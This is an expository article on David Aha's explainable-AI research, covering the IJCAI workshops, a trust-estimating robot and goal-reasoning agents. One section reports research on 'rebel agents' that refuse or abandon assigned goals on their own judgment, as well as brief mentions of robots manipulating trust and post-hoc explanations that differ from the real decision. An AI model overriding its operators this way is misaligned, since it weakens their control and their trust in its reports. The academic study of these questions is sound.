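# David W. Aha's work on explainable AI and the IJCAI workshops on the subject, 2017–2019

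## Explainable AI and the three IJCAI workshops

David W. Aha is an artificial intelligence researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL). According to an undated Lehigh University biography, he joined NRL in 1992, two years after his doctorate, led its Adaptive Systems Section from 2007 to 2019, and then became director of the Navy Center for Applied Research in AI. He launched the UCI Repository, a public collection of machine learning datasets. He led or co-led evaluation teams for several programs of DARPA, the US defense research agency, including its program on explainable AI. From 2017 to 2019, he co-organized the first three workshops on explainable AI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences.

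Explainable AI (XAI) refers both to AI systems that can give users reasons for their decisions and show how they will behave, and to the research field that builds these systems. Many of the systems in Aha's work are agents, programs that observe an environment and choose actions in it, sometimes by controlling a robot or a drone. An agent's operator gives it tasks and relies on the results. For a military laboratory, the practical question is whether explanations help operators rely on an agent when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

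Two of Aha's older interests, goal reasoning and case-based reasoning, shape his approach. Goal reasoning is an agent's ability to deliberate about its goals and choose, change or drop them while it acts. An underwater vehicle mapping the seabed might detect an unknown vessel and follow it instead, and its operator would want to know why the map is unfinished. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution, much as a mechanic who hears a familiar rattle might start with the repair that worked last time. In *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application*, Aha (1998) presented it as an increasingly popular way to design expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's advice.

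Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, three researchers at the University of Melbourne, recalled in *Explainable AI* (2017) that explanation had been an important topic in expert systems during the 1980s and 1990s. A system such as MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, chained together if-then rules that people had written, so it could print a trace of the rules behind its advice. A deep neural network computes its answer from many numerical weights, none of which can be read as a reason. By November 2017, Gunning was justifying DARPA's program by pointing to the opacity of machine learning models (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI*, 2017).

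### Melbourne, 2017

The first workshop took place on 20 August 2017, one of 39 at that year's conference. A workshop on goal reasoning met the day before. IJCAI's official program, *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the conference theme as "Autonomy and AI", which the organizers chose to prompt debate about limits and safeguards for AI systems with more freedom to act.

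Aha had five co-organizers: Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley; Michael Pazzani, who works on machine learning; Darryn Reid of Australia's defence science agency; Claude Sammut, a roboticist; and Peter Stone of the University of Texas. The surviving list of invited talks names eight speakers, but it is a repost of an advance version with one title still to come, so the final program may have differed. Darrell's *Deep Learning for Perception, Action, and Explanation* was about neural networks trained to produce explanations in ordinary language or in pictures. Freddy Lecue, of the consulting firm Accenture, planned to describe a system that explained abnormal travel expenses among more than 80 million expense lines. Barry Smyth of University College Dublin was to speak on recommender systems, and Reid on uncertainty, resource allocation and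 trust. Raymond Sheh of Curtin University, who gave the opening presentation, sorted methods of explanation by people's reasons for wanting one.

The abstract most relevant to operators was by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. An agent plans with its own model of the task, which he called *M*. The person working with it has a different model, *M*ₕ, of how the agent works. Where the two differ, sensible behavior can look like a mistake. Suppose a robot takes a longer route because it knows a corridor is crowded. Its human partner, who doesn't know about the crowd, sees a pointless detour. According to Kambhampati, the robot can either behave in a way close to what *M*ₕ predicts, which here means taking the corridor and losing time, or bring *M*ₕ closer to *M* through dialogue, by telling its partner about the crowd.

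This scheme does not depend on machine learning, and neither did the approach that Daniele Magazzeni of King's College London presented in his talk. Magazzeni, who chaired the conference's workshop program and joined Aha as an organizer the following year, spoke about automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. A planner works from an explicit model of actions and their effects, and Magazzeni proposed using that model as common ground with the user. He acknowledged that planning algorithms do not solve problems the way people do, so a user may understand every action in the model and still not see why the planner chose a particular sequence.

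The contributed papers ranged from a survey of explanation in machine learning to a paper on explainable planning by Maria Fox, Derek Long and Magazzeni. Ian Watson, who works on case-based reasoning, writes on the University of Auckland's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* page that he began researching the subject after attending the workshop.

### Stockholm, 2018, and the question of scope

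Aha and Darrell organized the second workshop, in July 2018, with Magazzeni and Patrick Doherty of Linköping University. IJCAI's *Workshops* (2018) lists it as part of a three-day federation of four workshops on fairness, interpretability and explainability. The other three had "machine learning" or "deep learning" in their titles.

*IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, the call for papers that Magazzeni (2018) circulated that April, defines an explainable AI system as one that shows its users how it represents a task and why it decides as it does, to help them do better at a related task of their own. The organizers' main example was a delivery drone with a remote operator. The drone would explain why it is operating normally and in which situations it will deviate, for instance by refusing to set down a fragile package in an unsafe place. The operator could then better manage a set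 of such drones.

Much of this example's value is in its second half, where the drone explains when it would refuse a delivery. This gives the operator a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets them predict what it will do, whereas an explanation after a refusal helps with only one package. Someone in charge of ten drones can then tell which of them needs attention and which is hovering over a wet porch for a known reason. The organizers' definition also implies that an explanation fails if it pleases the operator but doesn't help them manage the deliveries better. The same call gives a similar medical example, in which a decision aid explains why it recommends aggressive surgery so that the doctor can provide better care.

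The organizers wrote that the workshop would concentrate on agents because of "human-machine teaming needs", and that the models to be explained could be learned, hand-coded or both. Aha argued for the same breadth on 25 June, shortly before the Stockholm meeting, in an invited talk at a Delft workshop on explainable planning, which is research on explaining why an automated planner chose one sequence of actions over another. In the abstract of his talk, printed in ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), Aha observed that the 11 projects in DARPA's program shared a focus on machine learning, so that "it could have been called XML rather than XAI". He wrote that the IJCAI workshop had a broad focus that was not limited to machine learning. Aha, who had a leading part in evaluating the DARPA program, also credited it with making AI researchers aware that they need to work with social scientists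 and others to design and evaluate explainable systems.

The questions in the Delft organizers' call are a good argument for Aha's position. The organizers asked how a planner can explain that no solution exists, or which constraint the user would have to relax to get one, and how it should answer someone who asks why it is taking so long. These questions arise even when people wrote the planner's entire model by hand. An account of explainable AI that covered only learned models would omit them, along with much of the software that decides what an autonomous vehicle does next. Aha also had a personal stake in the matter, since the Delft program included two papers he had co-written, one of them on agents that rebel against their goals.

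Even so, the Stockholm call was less neutral between techniques than Aha's remark might suggest. It described the problem as more urgent because of growing reliance on learned models. It also put deep learning first among the areas where explanation matters, ahead of other kinds of machine learning and of symbolic methods. The workshop was open to work on planners and hand-built models, but neural networks were much of the reason for holding it.

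### A survey of the workshop's own reading list

Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg had made a different complaint in the paper already mentioned, which they submitted to the Melbourne workshop. Its subtitle begins "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", after a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who held that programs are hard to use because programmers design them for themselves. Miller and colleagues thought explainable AI was heading the same way, with researchers building explanations that satisfied researchers, even though philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had written extensively about how people explain things to one another.

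To test this, they used the "Related Work" list on the workshop's website as it stood on 16 May 2017. The organizers had invited people to send in papers, so the list gave some idea of what the community considered relevant, and the three had contributed nothing to it. They set aside one of its 23 papers, a survey of the psychology of explanation, and scored the other 22. They judged 17 of those to be about explainable AI.

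Each paper received two scores. The first, from 0 to 2, measured how much it drew on social science. A paper scored 1 if it cited at least one article on human explanation that was based on experiments with people and contributed to the understanding of explanation outside AI. It scored 2 if it also described an algorithm for generating explanations derived from such research. The second score recorded whether the paper's evaluation used data from studies of human behavior.

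Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 scored 0 for social science, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The last remained unscored because Miller and colleagues could not find a copy of the article it cited. Four papers had evaluated their work with human data and ten had not; the question did not apply to the other three, which were reviews or position papers. (In their text the three write that only four papers cited relevant social science, but their table gives five.)

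The paper-by-paper scores in Miller and colleagues' appendix show that none of the four papers with human data cited social science that met the criterion, so no paper on the topic had both. The only score of 2 went to a 2005 survey of explanation in case-based reasoning. Miller and colleagues exempted that survey from the evaluation score because surveys present no algorithm, although a score of 2 was supposed to require one. If that rule is applied strictly, no paper on the topic had a method built on social science.

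The appendix is also relevant to Aha's argument about scope. Of the five papers with some link to social science, two were about planning, two were about case-based reasoning, and only one, a position paper, was about machine learning. Five papers are too small a sample to prove much, but they suggest that a workshop limited to learned models would have lost most of the psychology on its reading list.

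Miller and colleagues fairly called the survey lightweight and illustrative. It is evidence about what researchers read and how they tested their work, but it does not show that their explanations were bad. A well-known method for explaining classifiers, by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, received one of the zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues had run their own experiments to work out what people want from an explanation. Miller and colleagues praised that work and argued that researchers who cannot run such experiments would do better to start from what psychologists already know.

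They summarize findings from psychology that would change how the delivery drone talks to its operator. People who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of something else. An operator who asks why the drone kept the package may mean "why didn't you leave it on the porch?" or "why didn't you try the neighbor?", and an answer to one can be useless for the other. People also expect one or two causes rather than the complete chain, and they prefer causes that are abnormal or close to the event. They treat an explanation as part of a conversation, so they expect it to be relevant and no longer than necessary.

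Their summary includes the finding that people judging an explanation give disproportionate weight to simplicity, even over the likelihood that the cited cause is true. Miller and colleagues concluded that simpler explanations may serve better where the main goal is to establish trust. But an operator can accept a simple explanation, trust the drone more and still be wrong about what it will do next. Operators' approval of the drone's explanations is therefore weak evidence that they trust it only when that trust is warranted.

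### Macau, 2019

Miller (2019) issued the call for the third workshop, *CFP*, as primary contact, and organized the workshop with Rosina Weber of Drexel University, Aha and Magazzeni. Parts of the text repeat the call for the Stockholm workshop, including the drone, the medical decision aid and the point that users need explanations regardless of how a system acquired its models.

The Macau organizers dropped the phrase about human-machine teaming and the operator managing several drones. In their example, the drone explains why it is operating normally or why it "suspends its behavior", but no longer predicts when it will behave differently. They began with people's need to understand decisions and judge whether they are correct, and gave ethics and trust as the reasons, whereas the Stockholm organizers had defined explainable AI by the user's performance on a task.

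The Macau call was also much more specific about measurement. The Stockholm call had included only the question of how researchers should measure the quality of an explanation. In the Macau call, the organizers objected that AI researchers had demonstrated their successes with measures of accuracy, which don't show whether the people who receive a decision understand it. They suggested measuring the user's satisfaction, how well the user's mental model matches the system, and how well the human and system perform a task together. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a drone operator may be satisfied with an explanation that leaves a false picture of the drone, or may have an accurate picture but be too busy to act on it. The list of topics grew to include the psychological and philosophical foundations of explanation, interaction design and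 evaluation.

The workshop met on 11 August 2019. Miller, Weber and Magazzeni (2020), in *Report on the 2019 International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence*, counted more than 160 registered attendees, which made it the largest workshop at the conference. The workshop had one invited talk and 23 oral presentations, and closed with an audience discussion of the state of research on explainable AI. Aha helped organize the workshop but was not an author of the report.

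The Macau call for papers mostly met the 2017 objection as a statement of what the field should do, as one would expect with one of the objectors writing to prospective authors. Whether the research had changed is harder to say, because a call shows what organizers hope to receive and attendance shows interest. The natural check would be to score the 23 Macau presentations by the rules that Miller and colleagues had applied to the Melbourne reading list, but the published figures don't include such a count.

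### After Macau

The 2020 workshop was not held until 8 January 2021, with separate sessions timed for the Americas and for Europe. According to the IJCAI Workshop on XAI site, Aha was again an organizer, alongside Miller, Weber, Magazzeni and Ofra Amir of the Technion in Israel, and he and Weber opened and closed the American sessions. These began under the heading "Human-Centered XAI" with an invited talk by Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University on how physicians explain a changed diagnosis. Mueller had co-written *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's program that cites work in psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. Another speaker reported how explanations of automated hints affected students using a tutoring system. In the European sessions, Courtney Ford, Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane presented studies of people trying to debug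 an image classifier using explanations.

Studies with people had thus become a visible part of the program. The program also still included planning, with papers on explaining routes, search and the choices of game-playing programs. Another invited speaker, Alan Fern of Oregon State University, gave a talk titled "Don't Get Fooled by Explanations".

The series continued without its founders. The IJCAI Workshop on XAI (2024) ran over two days in August 2024. The IJCAI Workshop on XAI (2025) took place on 17 August 2025, and its organizers took its questions almost word for word from the Macau call, including how to assess the quality of an explanation. It had a general track and special tracks for human-centered XAI, explainable sequential decision-making (which includes planning), and interpretable machine learning. Its six organizers came from a younger group of researchers and included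 neither Aha nor any of his co-organizers from 2017 to 2019.

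## A robot that explains why it changed its behavior

By 2014, Aha was working with Michael Floyd and Michael Drinkwater of Knexus Research Corporation, a company in Virginia, on a simulated robot that changes how it carries out a task until its operator stops objecting. In 2016 and 2017, Floyd and Aha added a way for the robot to explain these changes.

Operators want different things from a robot. In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014), Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha give the example of a robot crossing a city. One operator trusts it more the sooner it arrives, however close it comes to obstacles. Another prefers a slow trip with plenty of clearance, so a change that pleases the first will displease the second. Preferences also vary with the job, and an operator who usually wants speed may want care when the robot is carrying hazardous material.

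The robot has to estimate the operator's trust from the operator's actions, because someone in the middle of a military operation may not have time to answer questions. Floyd and colleagues called this inverse trust because research on trust between programs usually measures how much an agent trusts others, while here the agent estimates how much someone else trusts it.

### Estimating trust from interruptions

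In the first version, a completed command raises the estimate and an interrupted one lowers it. An interruption means that the operator tells the robot to stop and gives it a new command. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, also counted failed commands against the robot. Their formula is:

Trust(A–B) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *cmd*ᵢ, for *i* = 1 to *n*

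Here *n* is the number of commands the operator gave between times A and B, and *cmd*ᵢ is 1 if the robot completed the command and −1 if it failed or the operator interrupted it. The weight *w*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, depends on how the robot behaved, so an interruption after the robot injured someone would count for more than an interruption because it was slow. Time A is when the robot adopted its current behavior, so every new behavior starts from zero.

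The robot compares the total with two thresholds, which the researchers set at 5.0 and −5.0 in their experiments. If the total reaches 5.0, the robot concludes that its behavior is trustworthy and keeps it. If the total falls to −5.0, the robot changes its behavior. Between the thresholds, it continues as before and keeps updating the total.

Some evidence supported this approach. Earlier research had found that a robot's performance was the strongest influence on people's trust in it. Kaniarasu and colleagues had also tested a similar measure, which counted warnings and manual takeovers, and found that it closely matched operators' answers to trust surveys. But their measure could only detect falling trust. Floyd and colleagues added completed tasks as a sign of rising trust. This sign is less reliable, because the robot counts a lack of interruption as approval even when the operator is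 busy elsewhere or trusts the robot too much.

It also treats every interruption as a criticism, although the operator may have received new orders. Floyd and colleagues acknowledged this but assumed such interruptions would be rare. More recently, Garcia Cardenas and Tapus (2025) used additional signals in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction*, including blink rate, skin response, facial temperature and task performance while people controlled a robot remotely.

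Even with better signals, designers would still have to decide what the robot should do with its estimate of trust. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) cites simulations by Guo, Shi and Yang in which a robot could "manipulate" a person's trust unless its designers explicitly rewarded it for gaining trust. Floyd's robot has no such incentive to keep trust low because it always tries to raise it, but its algorithm does not respond when trust is already too high.

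### Reusing past adaptations

In this work, a behavior is a set of values for the settings the robot can adjust. In the first experiments, a wheeled vehicle in a simulated town had two settings. Its speed ranged from 0.5 to 10 meters per second, and its padding, the distance it tried to keep from obstacles, ranged from 0.1 to 2 meters. Each setting had 20 possible values, so the robot had 400 behaviors to choose from. An interruption did not indicate which setting was wrong.

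A robot with no relevant experience starts from the rejected behavior that took longest to reach −5, on the assumption that it came closest to being acceptable. It then tries a new behavior that differs from that one as little as possible. Floyd and colleagues call this a random walk. It is hard on the operator because no command can count for more than 1, so the robot rejects a behavior only after at least five interruptions or failures.

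Case-based reasoning, Aha's older interest, shortens the search. When the robot finds a behavior that its operator accepts, it stores a case containing the behaviors the operator rejected, the time each took to reach −5, and the behavior that finally worked. With a new operator, the robot compares the rejections so far with those in its stored cases, matching only behaviors that are at least 95% similar and then comparing how long they lasted. It ignores cases whose final behavior this operator has already rejected and tries the final behavior from the most similar remaining case. If no case fits, it returns to the random walk. The reasoning is that operators who reject the same behaviors after similar amounts of time will probably accept the same final behavior.

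In an example with illustrative numbers, a robot patrols a street at 2 meters per second with 1 meter of padding, stopping to scan suspicious objects. It completes the first patrol, which adds 1 to the estimate. The operator then interrupts the next eight because they are taking too long, and each interruption subtracts 0.75. The estimate is now 1 − (8 × 0.75) = −5, and the robot drops this behavior after 18 minutes.

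The robot has two stored cases that begin with the same rejected behavior. In the first, the rejection took 20 minutes, and the operator later accepted a speed of 6 meters per second with 0.6 meters of padding. In the second, it took an hour, and the operator later accepted the original speed with longer scans. Since the current rejection took 18 minutes, which is much closer to 20 than to 60, the robot switches to the first case's settings. It completes the next five patrols, each with a weight of 1, and the estimate reaches 5. With a random walk, the robot might have tried 2.5 meters per second next and left the operator dissatisfied for another 15 minutes.

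The operators in the experiments were themselves programs. The speed-focused operator had a 95% chance of interrupting if a trip took more than 15 seconds and a 5% chance if the robot hit an obstacle. The safety-focused operator had these probabilities the other way round, and the balanced operator had a 95% chance in both situations. In a fourth condition, the researchers picked one of the three at random for each search. They ran 500 searches per condition and counted how many behaviors the robot tried, on average, before it found an acceptable one:

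| Simulated operator | Random walk only | With stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Chosen at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |

Both methods ended with similar behaviors, so the benefit of the cases was a much shorter search. Each rejected behavior takes at least five interruptions or failures, so a random walk would subject the speed-focused operator to a minimum of close to a hundred, which few real operators would tolerate. With stored cases, the minimum falls to about three. These averages hide the long searches at the start, however. The robot stores a case only after a search that needed the random walk, and it stored 24 for the speed-focused operator. The other 476 searches were short because the robot could reuse the cases from those 24 long ones.

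The speed-focused operator never accepted a padding of 0.9 meters, although 0.8 and 1.0 could both work. At 0.9, the planned route went through a narrow gap between two objects, so the robot had to slow down and ran out of time. A smaller padding made the gap easy to pass, and a larger one sent the robot on a slightly longer but easier route. The robot could learn to avoid 0.9 without any record of the gap, so it could not have given the gap as a reason.

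### Learning what "go faster" means

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha then let the operator comment as well as interrupt. Their paper appeared in *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development*, edited by Hüllermeier and Minor (2015). The robot has no built-in meanings for these comments. It stores each comment with its behavior at the time. Once it finds an acceptable behavior, it records whether each setting went up, went down or stayed the same. If the operator says "go faster" when the robot is moving at 1 meter per second, and it ends up at 5 with the same padding, it links the phrase to higher speed and unchanged padding. It counts how often each link occurs, and the next time the operator uses the phrase, it makes the most frequent change.

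The test was a patrol with six suspicious objects, up to three of which were real threats. The robot could now also adjust how long it scanned an object and from how far away, giving it 16,000 possible behaviors. There were two operators, again simulated. Both always interrupted if the robot missed or misclassified an object, and both had a 5% chance of interrupting after a collision. The speed-focused operator had a 95% chance of interrupting a patrol that took more than 120 seconds, compared with 5% for the detection-focused one.

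Comments significantly reduced the number of behaviors that the robot had to try, even when the operator commented at only 5% of interruptions. Commenting at more than 15% made no significant further difference. The robot also learned some unexpected meanings. It often linked comments about speed to less padding as well as higher speed, because a robot that passes closer to obstacles can use narrow passages and take tighter turns. This made it faster, but less padding also makes collisions more likely.

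### From feedback to explanations

The 2015 paper ended with a plan to run this process in reverse. Before changing its behavior, the robot would search its records for similar changes and use the comments that went with them to identify the operator's probable complaint. In the patrol example, the robot would match an increase in speed to the comment "go faster" and could say that it had sped up because the operator found it too slow.

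At a 2016 conference, Floyd and Aha presented an explanation layer that drew its explanations from operators' comments. In the extended journal version, Floyd and Aha (2017) describe how the robot reuses information from stored adaptation cases, so it needs no additional knowledge to explain itself. They wanted its explanations to be simple and concise, broadly in line with the psychology research that Miller and colleagues summarized.

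They evaluated the layer in the same kind of simulated setting. The robot used 25 cases from *How Much Do You Trust Me?* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2014), learned on patrols with speed-focused and detection-focused operators. It also used the comments learned in the 2015 experiment from operators who gave one at every interruption. They tested whether the robot's explanations agreed with the operator's view. In 2016, Floyd and Aha reported that the explanations closely matched the operator's feedback, and the 2017 abstract reports that they "closely align with an operator's assessment of the robot's behavior".

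The comments behind these explanations came from simulated operators, and neither abstract mentions human participants. In 2015, the researchers still listed user studies as future work. A simulated operator assesses the robot by a rule the researchers wrote, such as a tendency to interrupt after 120 seconds. When the robot names the right complaint, it has inferred something about that rule from interruptions and comments alone. This technical result could be useful to a person. If an operator stops a patrol because of new orders and the robot says it will speed up because it was too slow, the operator can see at once that it has misunderstood.

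But an explanation can match the operator's complaint and still not help the operator judge the robot. In the patrol example, "I sped up because you found me too slow" would be correct but would leave out that the robot now plans to pass 40 centimeters closer to obstacles, including people. Hearing the complaint repeated may make the operator more confident just as the robot becomes more likely to hit something. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe "justified trust" as confidence in a machine whose actual capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behavior. A robot could give explanations that match every complaint and still lack the capabilities its operator expects.

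### Past cases as explanations for people

Better evidence on how people respond to past cases comes from outside robotics. In *Cases are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson of Indiana University tested a system that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal limit for driving. The system justified each prediction by citing a similar drinker from a set of 85 cases. They recruited 110 people and analyzed the answers of the 89 who correctly completed all 12 trials.

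Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, three times each. The simplest showed only the most similar case. Two others added a comparison with the current drinker, one as a table and the other in sentences. The fourth showed the most similar case alongside the most similar case with the opposite result. Participants rated whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they expected to trust the system's future decisions.

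None of the four received negative ratings overall, but people liked the pair of opposing cases least. After the researchers controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the cases were, the pair scored significantly below each of the others on all three questions. The added comparisons made no significant difference to the single case's ratings. It also didn't matter whether the system found the case through a series of questions or from a form the participant filled in.

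Designing explanations by popularity could exclude opposing cases, which scored low but can show how close a decision came to going the other way. A person needs to know that before relying on the decision. Gates and colleagues suggested that experts in a harder field might make more use of opposing cases. About 90% of their participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but the task needed no special expertise.

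The study also partly tested participants' judgment. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and the participants did not know which. Whether a prediction was correct affected all three ratings, and wrong predictions seemed to lower them, but the researchers left this for further study. Even a clear drop would not show that people could identify the errors, because the study did not ask them to. An earlier experiment with 184 people, by Eoin Kenny, Mark Keane and others, came closer to testing that ability. As Gates and colleagues summarize it, explanations by example mainly affected people's mental models of a classifier's mistakes.

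These participants saw the past case itself, while Floyd and Aha's robot gives a short reason derived from its cases. The Indiana results therefore support showing an operator the earlier patrol, including what the previous operator rejected and accepted, more strongly than they support stating the reason alone.

Other researchers have also studied trust in robots and similar agents that explain themselves. In the same year as Floyd and Aha's conference paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) developed a way for robots to generate explanations from their own decision algorithms and set out to measure the effect on trust. In a Delft thesis, Guan (2024) examined people's trust in an agent during a simulated search and rescue. The agent explained how much it trusted them and how it had changed its behavior as a result.

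*Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* reports an experiment that measured what supervisors did as well as what they said. The supervisors had their own task to do while the robot worked, so the researchers could see how willing they were to leave it alone. On this measure, explaining the robot's expected behavior helped counteract the effect of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar environment. These supervisors had heard what the robot was likely to do, whereas Floyd and Aha's operator would still have to infer that from the robot's reason for changing its behavior.

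## Agents that must explain why they changed or refused a goal

Floyd and Aha's robot could change how it carried out a task but always kept the task. An agent capable of goal reasoning can also replace its goal or refuse one, so its operator has more decisions to understand. Aha's group had been building such agents since about 2010. Their designs included an explanation generator, but its explanations were for the agent itself. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Exploration*, call these internal explanations; external explanations are for a person.

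Internal explanation is one step in goal-driven autonomy, a simple model of goal reasoning that Aha (2018) describes in *Goal Reasoning*, an article he wrote alone. A planner gives the agent a sequence of actions and the state it should expect to observe after each one. While acting, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It compares what it observes with what it expected. A difference between them is a discrepancy.
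2. It forms a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy. This is the internal explanation.
3. It uses the discrepancy, the hypothesis and the current state to formulate a new goal, if one is needed.
4. It updates its list of pending goals and chooses which to pursue next.

Aha's group installed an agent of this kind on a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle and told it to survey an area and return. During the mission, a simulated surface vessel crossed the area. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it concluded another vessel was in range and carried on. If it also detected sonar pings, it concluded the vessel was hostile and retreated to a safe point until the pinging stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay, where the vehicle was real but the other vessel was still simulated.

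To choose a goal, the vehicle needs only the explanation "There is a hostile vessel in range." A person who sees it circling at the safe point with the survey unfinished needs to know that it detected pings, that its designers programmed it to retreat when it does, and that it will resume the survey when the pings stop. The agent has this information, but Aha describes no component that would select the relevant parts and put them into words. Such an explanation could also expose an error. In the trials, a ping always meant a hostile vessel, but at sea it might come from a friendly one, and an operator who knew why the vehicle had retreated could correct it.

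Aha argued in the same article that agents advising people must explain their models and recommendations so that people can calibrate their trust in them. He cited a finding by Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen that an interface showing an agent's reasoning can increase an operator's awareness of the situation and trust in the agent. But greater trust is not necessarily better calibrated. Aha also warned that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He left it to future work to build and assess agents that explain their goals to people.

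### The case for explaining a refusal

Some of these agents may refuse an order even when the operator is present. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, define rebel agents as AI agents that can object to or reject goals or courses of action they are assigned, or challenge others' behavior. They use "rebellion" broadly, to include reluctance and mild protest. One example is an engineer who won't continue with a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw. They assume that a rebel will explain itself and negotiate where it can. In their view, a refusal can lower or raise trust, depending on its cause and how both sides behave afterwards.

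*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (2018), by Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues including Magazzeni and Aha, lists good reasons for an agent to refuse a goal. The agent may know something the operator doesn't, or have conflicting orders from two teammates. The goal may be unethical, impossible, unsafe or contrary to the limits of the task. An agent that can refuse is less predictable to the people working with it, so the team concluded that any such agent should also be able to explain its behavior.

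As with the drone in the Stockholm call, the explanation makes later flights more predictable only if the operator learns when the agent will refuse again. Dannenhauer and colleagues also point out that operators who know an agent can rebel may suspect rebellion whenever it surprises them. Such an agent therefore needs to explain itself even when it has followed its orders.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) also uses Kambhampati's other option, acting as people expect, and pairs it with explicit explanation. Behavior alone is less useful for explaining a refusal. A drone hovering over a package may be refusing to deliver it, waiting for something, or broken, and these can look the same from a distance.

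### Four flights of a delivery drone

Dannenhauer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a delivery drone that has a remote operator. The drone must collect a package, take it to a dropoff point across a body of water, and return to where it started. In the simplest version, it flies straight between these places, as the operator expects, so there is little to explain.

In the next version, the drone treats flying over water as dangerous, but the operator doesn't know this. The drone delivers the package by a slightly longer route around the water. It doesn't know that the operator wanted a direct flight, so it rebels without realizing it, and a drone that explained only its deliberate refusals would say nothing. The operator asks whether it was pursuing another goal, and the drone says no. The operator then asks whether its plan was the most efficient, and the drone says yes, given its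 preferences. It mentions the danger only when the operator asks why it didn't fly over the water.

In the third version, the operator knows about this preference and expects the drone to go around the water. On the way, a large fire blocks the drone's path, so it goes around the other side. After the delivery, it is low on fuel, and the only feasible way home is over the water. The operator can't see the fire and might conclude from the flight path that the drone picked up a second package near there and delivered it somewhere else. When asked, the drone explains that the fire blocked its way and that, with little fuel left, its desire to return home outweighed its preference for avoiding water.

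The third flight shows a weakness in the answer from the second. An operator who had heard only that flying over water was "too dangerous" could reasonably conclude that the drone would never take that route. The answer was true, but it left out that the drone would give up this preference if it ran short of fuel. To predict the flight home, the operator needed to know how the drone ranked its preferences.

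In the last version, the drone comes across a serious car crash. It abandons or suspends the delivery and airlifts the driver to a hospital, though Dannenhauer and colleagues concede that current drones may not be able to do this. This time, when the operator asks whether it was pursuing another goal, the drone says yes and adds that it is programmed to prevent loss of life and that the injuries looked serious. It didn't complete the delivery afterwards because carrying the driver had used too much fuel.

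These conversations take place after the flight, but Dannenhauer and colleagues also consider explanations during it. An operator watching the drone's position could ask about a detour immediately, or the drone could explain it without being asked. Explanations during the flight might lead the operator to question every harmless deviation. But if the operator saves all questions for the end, there may be dozens or hundreds, and the operator may decide that the drone is untrustworthy and stop using it.

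### Layers of reasons and their cost

Operators may want a short answer first and details later. Dannenhauer and colleagues propose answers in layers, each tied to a part of the agent's reasoning. An agent asked why it abandoned a goal might first answer that it had detected a discrepancy it couldn't resolve. If the operator asks why not, it would say that it could not perform a particular action needed to meet one of the goal's conditions. In the car-crash example, the drone might first say "I dropped the delivery", then that it had less fuel than planned, and finally that it could not fly to the dropoff point.

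To find these answers, the agent would trace its decisions backwards. It would start with the new goal and go back to the internal explanation that prompted it, then to the discrepancy, and then to the planner's reason for choosing the original plan. The agent would thus use its explanations to itself in explaining its decisions to people.

An agent needs additional knowledge to explain some changes of goal. Suppose its goal is to place one block stably on another, but it finds this impossible and settles for placing the block there whether or not it is stable. Its explanation has to show how the new goal relates to the old one, so the agent needs a record of how its possible goals are related.

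Tracing decisions backwards also requires a record of them. An agent may perform thousands of actions between conversations with its operator, and may suspend a goal, pursue another and return to the first with a new plan. Dannenhauer and colleagues ask how many rejected plans an agent should store as evidence for its choices. It could save memory by working out its reasons only when the operator asks, but the answer would then take longer. This later account might also be plausible but differ from how the agent made the decision.

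An agent that refuses a goal as unachievable would ideally show that every way of achieving it breaks one of the goal's conditions, but proving that no acceptable plan exists is not feasible in general. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest using explainable planning instead. The agent can test alternatives to its plan, or the operator can propose some and see why they fail. This supports only the weaker claim that the agent found no acceptable plan.

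A recent nurse-scheduling system shows how easily an explanation can confuse the two. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes an agent that incurs penalties for breaking rules, such as those on staffing or nurses' preferences. When someone asks why it didn't assign a particular shift, the program forces that assignment, searches for a new schedule and reports which rules the schedule breaks. In one example, the search took too long, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. The program still reported that "all possible schedules" would violate the agent's policies, but an unfinished search does not establish that. It added a note that other schedules might violate different policies. Of 12 people surveyed, five wanted more information about this answer, compared with three for an example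 in which the search was easy.

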